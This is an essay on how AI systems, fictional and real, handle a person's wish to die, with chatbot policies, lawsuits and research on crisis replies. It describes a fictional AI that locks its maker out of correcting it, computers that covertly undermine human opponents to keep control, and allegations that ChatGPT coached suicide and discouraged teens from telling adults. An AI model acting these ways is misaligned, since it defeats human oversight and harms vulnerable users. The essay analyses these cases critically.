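| She concludes that the Change will cause far more death than it prevented. | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees. | 1.002 |
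| Lawrence asks the AI to begin stimulating the pleasure center of his own brain. | 0.999 |

Prime Intellect must now undo the Change, but it doesn't have the resources to do so, and it breaks down.

Caroline wins by arguing in the AI's own terms that preventing death causes more of it. She doesn't appeal to a right to decide when to die, which would have been useless because the AI's ratio doesn't include one. Her argument works only because Lawrence never gave the AI a precise definition of "human", so it can't be sure whether people lost in pleasure still count as alive. Someone in Mara's position would have to find a similar flaw to be heard.

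The claim that everybody will eventually fall into the trap rests on probability. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of falling in each year, half of them would be lost after about 700 years. The claim assumes that nobody ever comes back and that the AI can't make the trap less dangerous. The second assumption is doubtful, since the AI had already made death contracts safer by adding a time limit.

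The same arithmetic is a problem for an AI that immediately grants every request to die. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance each year of a passing crisis in which they asked to die, about three in four would die this way within 1,400 years. People with very long lives therefore need some protection against brief crises, even in a society that respects a settled wish to die.

Lawrence's other mistake was to lose control of the machine. It locked him out of its settings on the night it saved Caroline. He might have been able to cut the power in the first few minutes, but he couldn't bring himself to do it. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel's website, Williams calls his fictional AI "under-engineered". It has no ethical system of its own, and its design doesn't separate short-term goals from fundamental ones. He thinks Lawrence's real failure was to build an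 AI that prevented him from fixing what was wrong.

After the breakdown, Caroline and Lawrence find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal again. They discover that another day of life is worth working for because they can't be certain of having it. But Williams suggests another reading, in which they are still inside the simulation and the AI has staged all this for their long-term happiness. In that case it never let anyone go, but learned to put less trust in what people think they need.

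### Leaving death to people

An AI could also stay out of the decision. In Neal Shusterman's *Scythe* trilogy (2016–2019), an AI called the Thunderhead governs the world well and has ended disease, poverty and death from old age. People who die in accidents or kill themselves are only "deadish", and a revival center soon restores them. To limit the population, an order of humans called scythes permanently kills a certain number of people. The Thunderhead takes no part in these killings and may not interfere with them.

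This arrangement keeps the AI from killing anyone, but it doesn't give the choice to the person whose life is at stake. Mara could die for good only if a scythe selected her, and scythes also select people who badly want to live, so the system can make both kinds of mistake. Some scythes come to enjoy killing, and the Thunderhead, which might have judged better, isn't allowed to intervene. Shusterman assumes that a world without natural death needs killers to control its population. A society with fewer births, or with volunteers like Mara, might need far fewer killers or none.

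The Culture, in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, is a civilization of thirty trillion people who live alongside benevolent AIs, the most powerful of which are called Minds. Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that its people normally live for 350 to 400 years. They reach the equivalent of their mid-twenties, age very slowly for three centuries, then age faster and die. There is no order of killers to end their lives. They see death as "giving shape to life" and think it bad manners to pretend that it is unnatural.

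Nothing in the Culture is compulsory. Some people choose biological immortality, some have their personality copied into an AI before they die, and others go into Storage, from which they can be woken centuries later.

At 300, Mara would be a few decades from the end of her long youth. She would then grow old and die without asking anyone, and no AI would need to judge whether her wish was settled. She would have to decide only if she wanted to keep living. Banks reverses the default that traps people in Williams's novel, and he also makes it easy to opt out.

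However, many people in the Culture may die out of custom rather than by deliberate choice. Someone who would have enjoyed another thousand years might die at 400 because staying on seemed rude. That would also be a mistake, though a much easier one to avoid than Caroline's situation.

The Culture does guard against killing. It offers a murderer treatment and assigns them a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. This fits Mill's principle about harm to others.

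Banks also leaves out many of the hard cases. People in the Culture can switch off pain and alter their mood at will, and they have no reason to fear hunger or disease. He wrote the AIs to be on good terms with them. A system that let people die by default would be much riskier in a world where many people were ill, poor or under pressure from relatives.

### How much can a story prove?

Asimov and Williamson imagined machines with similar instructions but opposite results. Stoddard observes that the motto of Williamson's humanoids has the same basic content as Asimov's Three Laws, yet the humanoids create a prison. In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", computers that obey the laws manage the world's economy. They make small errors that deprive their human opponents of money and influence, because the computers' continued control is best for humanity. Asimov presents this as good news.

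Williams and Banks have a similar disagreement about artificial pleasure. In Williams's novel, people who stimulate their own brains never return. In the Culture, nearly everyone has glands that release mood-altering drugs on command, with no addiction or side effects. Banks writes that if most people chose to spend their lives intoxicated, society would know something was wrong with reality and try to improve it. Neither author has evidence about what people would do over several centuries. Williams draws partly on his time among professional blackjack players, who were so skilled that winning bored them, but boredom with a job is weak evidence about how people would experience eternity.

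Some of the disagreement is about politics. Stoddard reads Asimov's and Williamson's robots as symbols of the state, and sees Asimov as sympathetic to economic planning and Williamson as warning against it. Banks says he thinks a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a free market, which fits his portrayal of machines as good at running things.

Plots also need conflict. If Prime Intellect had asked Caroline what she wanted and respected her answer, the novel might have ended much sooner. Benevolent AIs that sensibly handle a request to die would probably be underrepresented in fiction even if they were the most likely kind. The stories also influence one another. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard describes science fiction as a dialogue in which writers comment on earlier stories. Several novels with the same warning may therefore have taken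 it from a single source.

For these reasons, the stories can't tell us how likely an AI is to forbid death. They are better evidence of whether a particular set of instructions is safe, because a single plausible counterexample can reveal a gap. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* shows three flaws that a designer could check for: a ranking that treats death as worse than any violation of consent, a vague definition of "human", and a machine that its maker can no longer correct.

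We would need experiments to find out whether a real system would fail in the same ways. In Sermanet and colleagues' test, the Three Laws didn't make a language model treat every kitchen as dangerous. Such a model has learned from a lot of human writing what people usually mean by harm, which neither the humanoids nor Prime Intellect seems to know. But we can learn little from that test about a case like Caroline's, because she objected to something most people around her were happy to have.

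## What do chatbots do today when a user says they want to die?

The companies behind today's chatbots also write instructions for them in English, including some on how to respond to users who say they want to die. A user who says this to ChatGPT or Claude should get a sympathetic answer, a refusal to help them die, and a crisis line number. OpenAI may also alert a friend or relative if the user agreed to this beforehand.

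The companies wrote these rules for people in distress, not for someone like Mara, who is healthy and has had ten years to think. But they had to settle some of the same questions, including how much an adult's choice should count and when to tell somebody else.

### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The newest version, which OpenAI announced on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values. Two of them, minimizing harm and supporting human agency, conflict when an adult asks to die.

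The self-harm rules described here come from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Each rule in the document has one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. No user or company building an app on the model can override a root rule. One root rule bars the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. It also requires the model to tell the user that people care and can help, and to advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent.

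OpenAI's rule covers hints as well as direct statements. In one example, a user who has just lost their job asks where to buy an ordinary object that could be used for self-harm. The approved answer expresses concern and doesn't say where to buy it. Most people who buy that object don't plan to harm themselves, so OpenAI accepts some needless caution to catch the few who do.

This rule makes no exception for a wish to die that is settled, informed or long-held, so it would still apply to Mara after ten years of asking.

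OpenAI also limits how the model may try to change someone's mind. Its examples of bad answers to a suicidal user include one that says there are many great things to live for, one that changes the subject, and one that does little more than tell the user to find a therapist. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings, avoid unrealistic reassurance and help them feel heard. So ChatGPT is supposed to argue less than the second step of the ladder of intervention would allow. A separate rule forbids the model from steering users towards any agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts.

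#### When should the model step in?

Another root rule requires the model to try to prevent imminent real-world harm without "overstepping". In OpenAI's example, a user is worried about a stranger who won't leave the area outside their home. In the approved answer, the assistant tells the user to call emergency services. An answer in which the assistant contacts the police itself is labeled "Overstepping".

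That example is about a prowler, and a suicidal user might be unable or unwilling to make the call. But the example still suggests that OpenAI wants the person in danger to decide whom to involve, at least when they can.

In a second example, the model is watching a live video in which someone leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks away. It should say nothing until dark smoke appears. Williamson's humanoids wouldn't let Underhill's wife into the kitchen at all. Both systems have a duty to prevent harm, but the duty of OpenAI's model begins only at a certain threshold.

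If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. This could easily happen with a suicidal user. One root rule would support phoning the user's sister, for example, while another forbids sharing a user's private information without explicit permission. The default then favors staying silent. Inaction has a fairly clear meaning for a chatbot, but it would not for an AI that ran Mara's medicine.

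#### The 2026 passage on paternalism

OpenAI's newest Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a paternalistic model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a person might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and it may raise these points. But it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret.

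This would rule out one of the easiest ways to refuse Mara. If an AI predicted that she would be glad to be alive in 50 years, it could tell her so and explain why, but it could not act as though she had already changed her mind. The same principle protects people in a crisis, because the AI could not treat a prediction that someone will one day choose to die as that person's choice.

Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's position as warning people and then letting them make foolish decisions. That may be right for emails, but under the self-harm rule the model has to withhold its help however the user responds to the warning. He also criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. Mara's request is one such case, because supporting her agency and minimizing harm would lead to different answers.

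### Alerting a trusted person

In May 2026 OpenAI went a step further up the ladder. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult whom the company may contact if it is worried about them. It works as follows:

1. The user names a contact, who has a week to accept the role.
2. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
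3. If they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short message. It gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but includes no chat details.

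The feature extends an earlier one that alerts parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI also sets stricter rules for how its models respond to teenagers. In a December 2025 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company tells its models to put prevention and early intervention first when a teenager faces a credible risk, encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults, and refuse to help conceal harm. A soft paternalist would approve of treating teenagers differently from adults, since a 14-year-old's choice is more likely to be impulsive or uninformed.

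For adults, the alert is hard to call paternalistic in the strict sense, because the user has consented to it in advance, like someone who asks a friend to take their car keys if they drink too much. But the friend can keep the keys, whereas a ChatGPT user can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. The feature therefore helps people who are ambivalent about dying much more than those who are determined to die.

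OpenAI's trusted contact feature is slower than a crisis line. A 988 counselor can send emergency services during the call, while a trusted contact may not be notified for an hour and might be asleep when the notification arrives. OpenAI says the feature doesn't replace crisis services and that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the person is going through.

An AI in Mara's world could use the same arrangement. During a good decade, she might name a friend for the AI to tell if she ever wanted to die. After ten years of alerts, though, the friend would already know that she did. Telling other people is useful when they can offer something new, such as company, information or a second opinion on her state of mind. It does not settle what should happen if they have offered all of this and she still wants to die.

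### Claude's constitution and Anthropic's protocol

Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies less on fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its general-purpose models to have. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, except where mistakes would be very serious or where people could exploit a model that has no firm commitments.

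In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic worries about training the model to follow a rule such as "always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn from this that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and carry that attitude into other situations.

Under the constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions about matters within their own life and care about the user's long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Both appear in an unranked list of what makes help genuine. The example given for autonomy is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can object but should then fix it the programmer's way.

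A death is much harder to undo than a bad bug fix, but the constitution's guidance on autonomy is not limited to code. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, it says Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. This fits activities such as mountaineering, where the person accepts a risk to get something else. Anthropic probably did not mean it to cover someone whose aim is to die.

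Claude's constitution supports following "safe messaging" guidelines in some contexts. These guidelines aim to lower the risk to vulnerable people when discussing suicide, for example by leaving out details of methods. The right approach can depend on where Claude is being used, since a doctor using a medical tool may need facts that would be dangerous to give an anonymous member of the public.

Anthropic also has measures that don't depend on Claude's judgment. On Claude.ai, a small AI model called a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, Anthropic says, a banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or resources for the user's country. Anthropic offers a free safety plan as well. The banner may ease the worry about self-protective referrals, because the website can display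 a phone number while Claude continues the conversation.

Anthropic's published protocol also has procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user. Staff assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is, then choose a response. The protocol gives less detail about possible responses than OpenAI's description of Trusted Contact does.

Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, found in tests that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. This finding does not establish whether such responses help people.

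### How far up the ladder have chatbots gone?

| Step | What the companies do now |
|---|---|
| Declining to help | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm. Claude holds firm under pressure. |
| Dissuading | Both chatbots offer support and crisis resources. OpenAI discourages empty reassurance. |
| Alerting others | OpenAI can notify a parent or a trusted contact. |
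| Imposing delay | Neither company describes a compulsory wait. ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use. |
| Physical prevention | A chatbot cannot do this. |

Within a few years, chatbot safeguards have become more interventionist. Early ones mostly consisted of a refusal and a phone number. Developers then introduced systems that look for distress the user hasn't stated outright, and later introduced alerts to people outside the conversation.

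Other companies have instead restricted what teenagers can discuss with chatbots. In 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk about suicide or self-harm with teenagers and to direct them to expert resources. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s. Neither measure fits neatly on the ladder. Both reduce the danger of a harmful conversation by preventing the conversation, but a teenager who has nobody else to talk to also loses a chance to be heard.

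The newer steps mostly work by bringing in other people, and for adults they depend on prior agreement. They don't mean that chatbots will eventually move on to physical prevention. The next step might be a direct connection to emergency services, which would make consent a much more serious issue.

### Laws and lawsuits

Companies are also responding to legal pressure. SB 243, a California law in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a person's social needs through human-like conversation. Their operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses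 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Neither law requires a company to call the police or a relative, so OpenAI's alerts go beyond what either requires.

The duty to refer doesn't depend on how carefully the user has thought about dying. If SB 243 applied in Mara's world, the AI would have to give her a crisis line's details each time she asked to die, which would be a small nuisance but not a real barrier. The law sets a minimum requirement for companies and doesn't specify what should happen after a user declines the help.

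#### The Raine case

The best-known private lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. His parents claim in their amended complaint that OpenAI weakened its guidance to ChatGPT twice before his death. They say the company originally told the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 it told the model not to change the subject or end the conversation, and in February 2025 it removed suicide from its list of prohibited topics and told the model to take care in risky situations instead.

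Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. In its court filing, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The October 2025 Model Spec still tells the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when discussing mental health. This instruction is reasonable on its own, because a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take a sudden refusal as a rejection. Human counselors also keep talking, but they have supervisors, can send help, and will notice if the same person calls every night for months. The family's complaint is partly that a chatbot continued the conversation without comparable safeguards. Trusted Contact now provides a few of these, but only for adults who sign up.

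#### The states' suits

Eight American states sued OpenAI in separate courts on October 14, 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the newsletter Platformer, lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

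The eight states rely on consumer protection law. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT coaches people to commit suicide, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, while OpenAI misleads the public about how well it tests for safety. Arizona adds that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. If this is true, the chatbot was undermining the third step of the ladder while the company was building tools for it.

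OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children, will keep improving them, and wants rules for the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. AsiaOne notes that all of the allegations may date from before then, but the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

In these cases, a chatbot allegedly failed to protect someone. It is hard to imagine an adult with a settled wish to die suing because a chatbot gave them a helpline number. A company that expects to pay damages for mistaken deaths but never for mistaken refusals is in effect using the earlier decision rule with R, the loss from a mistaken refusal, close to zero. Its threshold for complying is then close to 100 percent, regardless of what threshold would be right for the user.

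Some pressures push the other way. People stop using a product that lectures them, and the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. But for requests to die, the legal risk probably outweighs these pressures.

### Asking about lawful assisted dying

Assisted dying is lawful medical help to end one's life, under conditions that vary by country. A terminally ill adult who lives where it is lawful might ask a chatbot how to apply. This is a question about a medical service, much like one about hospice care, but the person will use some of the same words as someone in crisis.

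The self-harm and mental health sections of the October 2025 Model Spec don't mention assisted dying. Several of its other rules seem relevant, and the answer depends on which of them the model applies:

- If the user asks whether euthanasia *should* be legal, the model should explain the laws and the main views without taking a side.
- If they ask who qualifies or which doctor to approach, the rule on medical and legal topics lets the model give information, but tells it to leave definitive advice to professionals.
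- If they ask for help with the act itself, the ban on enabling self-harm applies.
- If they ask whether they ought to go ahead, the closest example is a user who wonders whether to leave a partner. The approved answer there begins by telling them that only they can decide.

The most sensible response would be to explain the law, ask how the person is coping, mention palliative care and suggest talking to their doctor. This respects the person's choice and leaves the assessment to people who can examine them. A request for help writing the formal application would be harder. The application is ordinary paperwork for a lawful procedure, but a strict reader could call helping with it enabling.

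Anthropic's classifier looks for potential suicidal thoughts, so a careful question about assisted dying could also bring up the crisis banner. That would do little harm, although a dying person may find it insulting. A message to a trusted contact would be more serious, especially if the user hadn't yet told their family. OpenAI's human reviewers could distinguish such a question from a suicidal crisis, but its announcement doesn't explain how they should treat lawful assisted dying.

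These rules are of little help to Mara, because many assisted dying laws require a terminal illness and she has none. A chatbot could truthfully tell her that she doesn't qualify, but after that it would have only the self-harm rules to follow.

### What would change for a superintelligence?

Much of the caution in today's rules comes from the circumstances in which chatbots work, and some of those circumstances would disappear for a superintelligence. Imagining a more powerful ChatGPT is therefore a poor way to predict what a superintelligence would do.

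Chatbots have reason to be cautious because they usually can't verify what users tell them about themselves. Someone who claims to be 80 and terminally ill may be a healthy 15-year-old. AsiaOne reports that a researcher at Common Sense Media questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are children. An AI that had looked after Mara for 300 years would know her age, her health and most of her history, so this reason for caution would almost disappear.

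Knowing a lot about Mara could also lead the AI to rely on its own assumptions about her. OpenAI's newest rules on memory are meant to prevent this on a small scale. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the update, explains that a model should separate what a user said from what it inferred. The model should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

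In Mara's case, the second rule would justify caution in the first year and much less caution in the tenth. The third would stop an AI from citing her 300 years of eating and accepting treatment as proof that she doesn't mean what she says. But a root-level rule against self-harm would still block her request, because it outranks any instruction she can give.

Claude typically can't verify who it is talking to, so its constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best overall. If 1,000 people send the same request to die, and a mistaken death is 10 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, a chatbot that can't tell them apart should refuse them all unless at least 910 of the requests are sound. With 900 sound requests, it would still refuse everyone, so 900 people would be wrongly refused because of the other 100.

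An AI that knew each of the 1,000 people well could answer them separately, so Mara would no longer have to wait because a stranger who used the same words was having a terrible week. A weaker version of the problem would remain, since one AI might make the same error about everyone who resembled her. Other people might also learn of her death and be influenced by it.

Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to be careful, but it has nothing to do with whether dying would be good or bad for Mara. That fear might vanish if no court could hold the AI or its makers responsible. This would remove a bias towards refusing her, but also one of the few ways outsiders can punish a careless system. The law could also correct the bias by letting people sue over wrongful refusals, which would matter much more once a refusal could last for centuries.

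A chatbot has little power over a user who wants to die. If it refuses to help, the user can close the window and talk to someone else, so a mistaken refusal does fairly little harm and a very cautious policy is easy to defend. If a mistaken death is 100 times as bad as being wrongly turned away by a chatbot, the threshold for helping is 99 percent confidence that helping is right. If the refusal also kept the person alive against their will, and this were half as bad as a mistaken death, the threshold would fall to 67 percent (100/150). A refusal would therefore need much stronger evidence to justify it if the user had nowhere else to go.

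Today's chatbots and a benevolent superintelligence may also have different alignment targets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not as something its models should pursue on their own initiative. A benevolent superintelligence, as most people imagine it, would pursue that goal itself. Unlike a chatbot that follows a list of rules, it would have a motive to look for better ways of keeping Mara alive.

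## Do chatbots' responses to suicidal users help or harm?

A superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive would need to know which of today's methods work. Researchers have estimated how many suicidal people talk to chatbots and checked whether the replies match what clinicians recommend. They know much less about what happens to those people afterwards.

### How many people does this affect?

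OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplies that rate by 900 million weekly users to get 1.35 million people a week. The same person may be counted in many weeks, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total.

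The estimate depends on software that detects a rare kind of conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations. Suppose 1,500 of every million users show these signs, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Most alerts based on these flags would be false unless someone checked the flags first.

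### Do the replies match clinicians' advice?

In 2025, McBain and colleagues at the research organization RAND compared chatbots' answers to questions about suicide with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. The chatbots handled the least and most risky questions much as the clinicians would have, but were inconsistent on the ones in between. Later tests use whole conversations instead of single questions.

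The companies report large improvements on their own tests. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations for OpenAI found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so no chatbot could satisfy all of them every time.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed clear risk. In longer conversations it responded appropriately 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had both models take over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91 percent of these, and Opus 4.1 in 36 percent.

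Independent researchers have since tested newer models in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most of them three messages long, and a checklist for each. The best of 25 models met 88.4 percent of the checklist criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4 percent. The models seldom wrote anything harmful or moralizing. They did worst when they had to take an active step, such as calming a situation down, where the median model met only 46 percent of the criteria.

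Models left out at least one recommended step, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35 percent of the conversations where they fully recognized the crisis. Most of these replies offered some route to human help. The checklist also favors long answers, and adjusting for length moves the top model to seventh place.

Rein and colleagues then showed models replies that met the criteria they had missed. For 85 percent of the lost marks, a model could tell which reply met the criterion but did not judge it the better message. Either the models or the clinicians could be right, and a checklist written by clinicians can't settle which. A superintelligence might also disagree with clinicians, and we would need to know what happened to the users to find out who was right.

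#### What happens when the user says no?

A person in crisis may turn down a referral, so a test that stops at a chatbot's first reply misses how it responds to the refusal. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a scripted user held 150 conversations with each of 17 chatbots in September 2026. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

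Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

Repeating a referral is different from paying attention to the user's safety, however. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. Chatbots that stopped giving referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make it easier for the user never to tell another person.

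When chatbots urged users to seek outside help, they asked what was stopping the user in only 2 percent of replies. Nepal and colleagues point out that people who train the public in suicide prevention treat such obstacles as central. They also accept that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Asking Mara about her reasons might reveal something new, even after ten years of requests.

The scripted user had no age or history and always refused in the same words. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps.

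For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers ran the same prompts in the app itself, on accounts for 13-year-olds, before and after OpenAI introduced its teen version in August 2026. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of these prompts called for a crisis resource.

| What the reply did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline (suicide and self-harm prompts only) | 88% | 77% |
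| Referred the teenager to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The clinical reviewers thought much of the newer advice was sound, and in some areas better than before. But only 13 percent of ChatGPT's newer replies contained a question, compared with nearly all of the earlier ones. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these differences.

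#### Why a good reply may not help

A chatbot's reply can follow every guideline and still have no effect. A referral works only if the user reads it, acts on it and reaches someone who helps. According to Nepal and colleagues, only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes toward doing so but not, on average, their behavior.

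Ratings also depend on the guidelines being right. If repeating a hotline number annoys people so much that they stop talking, a chatbot that repeats it could score higher while doing more harm. Rein and colleagues don't claim that their scores predict real-world harm, and they found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

### What happens to the people who use them?

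Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether a chatbot changes how people feel. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reviews such trials and says that they report fewer symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems but tend to exclude anyone at acute risk. The trials also use specialized chatbots, such as Therabot, which was tested in 2025 after specialists adapted it for mental health treatment. Most people in a crisis are likely to open whichever general chatbot they already have.

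Smaller studies have similar gaps:

- *Safety and User Experience* describes a two-week trial with 160 adults, which compared a version of the therapy chatbot Woebot that used generative AI with one that followed fixed rules. Nobody went without a chatbot, and the researchers did not follow people up afterwards.
- Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, assigned 45 students to a specialized chatbot, a general one or a website that taught mindfulness skills. They state that their results do not establish a clinical benefit.
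- *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized study of an AI stress exercise. The researchers gave participants helpline numbers but did not ask them about suicide.
- Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a mental health chatbot. Depression and anxiety fell substantially within 10 weeks, but the study had no comparison group. People often look for help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway.

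None of these studies can tell us whether a suicidal person is safer with ChatGPT than without it.

#### What suicidal users report

Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and a small group credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. They may well be right, but the study had no comparison group to show how many would have recovered without it. It also could not include people who had given up on Replika or had died.

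Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three-quarters of the whole group said their conversations were often helpful or relieving, and 3 percent said they were often harmful or made things worse.

People with recent suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as everyone else but more harm and more reliance on the chatbot. The researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced a false belief. Forty-four percent of people without active suicidal thoughts had experienced at least one of these, compared with 67 percent of those with active thoughts and 90 percent of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year.

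Chatbots may respond worse to people who are more unwell, perhaps because these people raise subjects on which chatbots are more likely to fail. People in a worse state may also be more likely to notice or remember a bad reply. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish these explanations. But people who used chatbots more often did not report more bad replies, which does not fit well with the simplest theory, that more use means more harm.

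The chatbots were least helpful with the most serious need, staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. Of the participants who considered this very important, only 61 percent said that AI often helped them do it. Among people who answered a question about delaying action on such urges, those who had delayed were more likely to say that a chatbot had helped them organize their thoughts. A chatbot can give this modest help without arguing anyone out of acting on an urge.

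### What can a death or a lawsuit establish?

NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died in 2025. She had told ChatGPT she was suicidal but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The chatbot had recommended the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

The record of such a conversation can show what the person disclosed and how the chatbot replied, but not what she would have done without the chatbot. She might have told a friend, or told nobody and died sooner.

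A court can examine more evidence than a journalist, including a company's internal documents and expert testimony. It may then decide whether the company was careless and whether that probably contributed to a particular death. The lawsuits over ChatGPT allege both, which doesn't prove either. Even a verdict against OpenAI would not show whether chatbots increase or reduce suicides overall, because people whom a chatbot helped through a suicidal crisis have no reason to sue.

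It is impossible to judge chatbots' overall effect on suicide from individual deaths. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Its users are not representative of the world's population, so the true figure could be quite different. But if chatbots prevented or caused 1 percent of these deaths, nobody could detect that difference of 800 people a year by counting lawsuits.

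Individual cases are much better at exposing specific failures. If a log shows a chatbot encouraging someone to die, its safeguards failed, and the company doesn't need statistics to know it should fix them.

### Do stronger interventions work?

#### Crisis lines and human callbacks

A referral to a crisis line is the most common intervention. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89 percent of respondents said a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them thought that it should. People who received this suggestion more frequently were not detectably more likely to contact a professional, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a one-third fall in the odds of doing so to an 86 percent rise.

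Suggesting a friend or relative looked more promising, and was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This could be because chatbots suggest friends mainly to users who mention having some. The newer ChatGPT names trusted adults more often and hotlines less often, which might be less of a setback than it seems if the suggestion itself helps.

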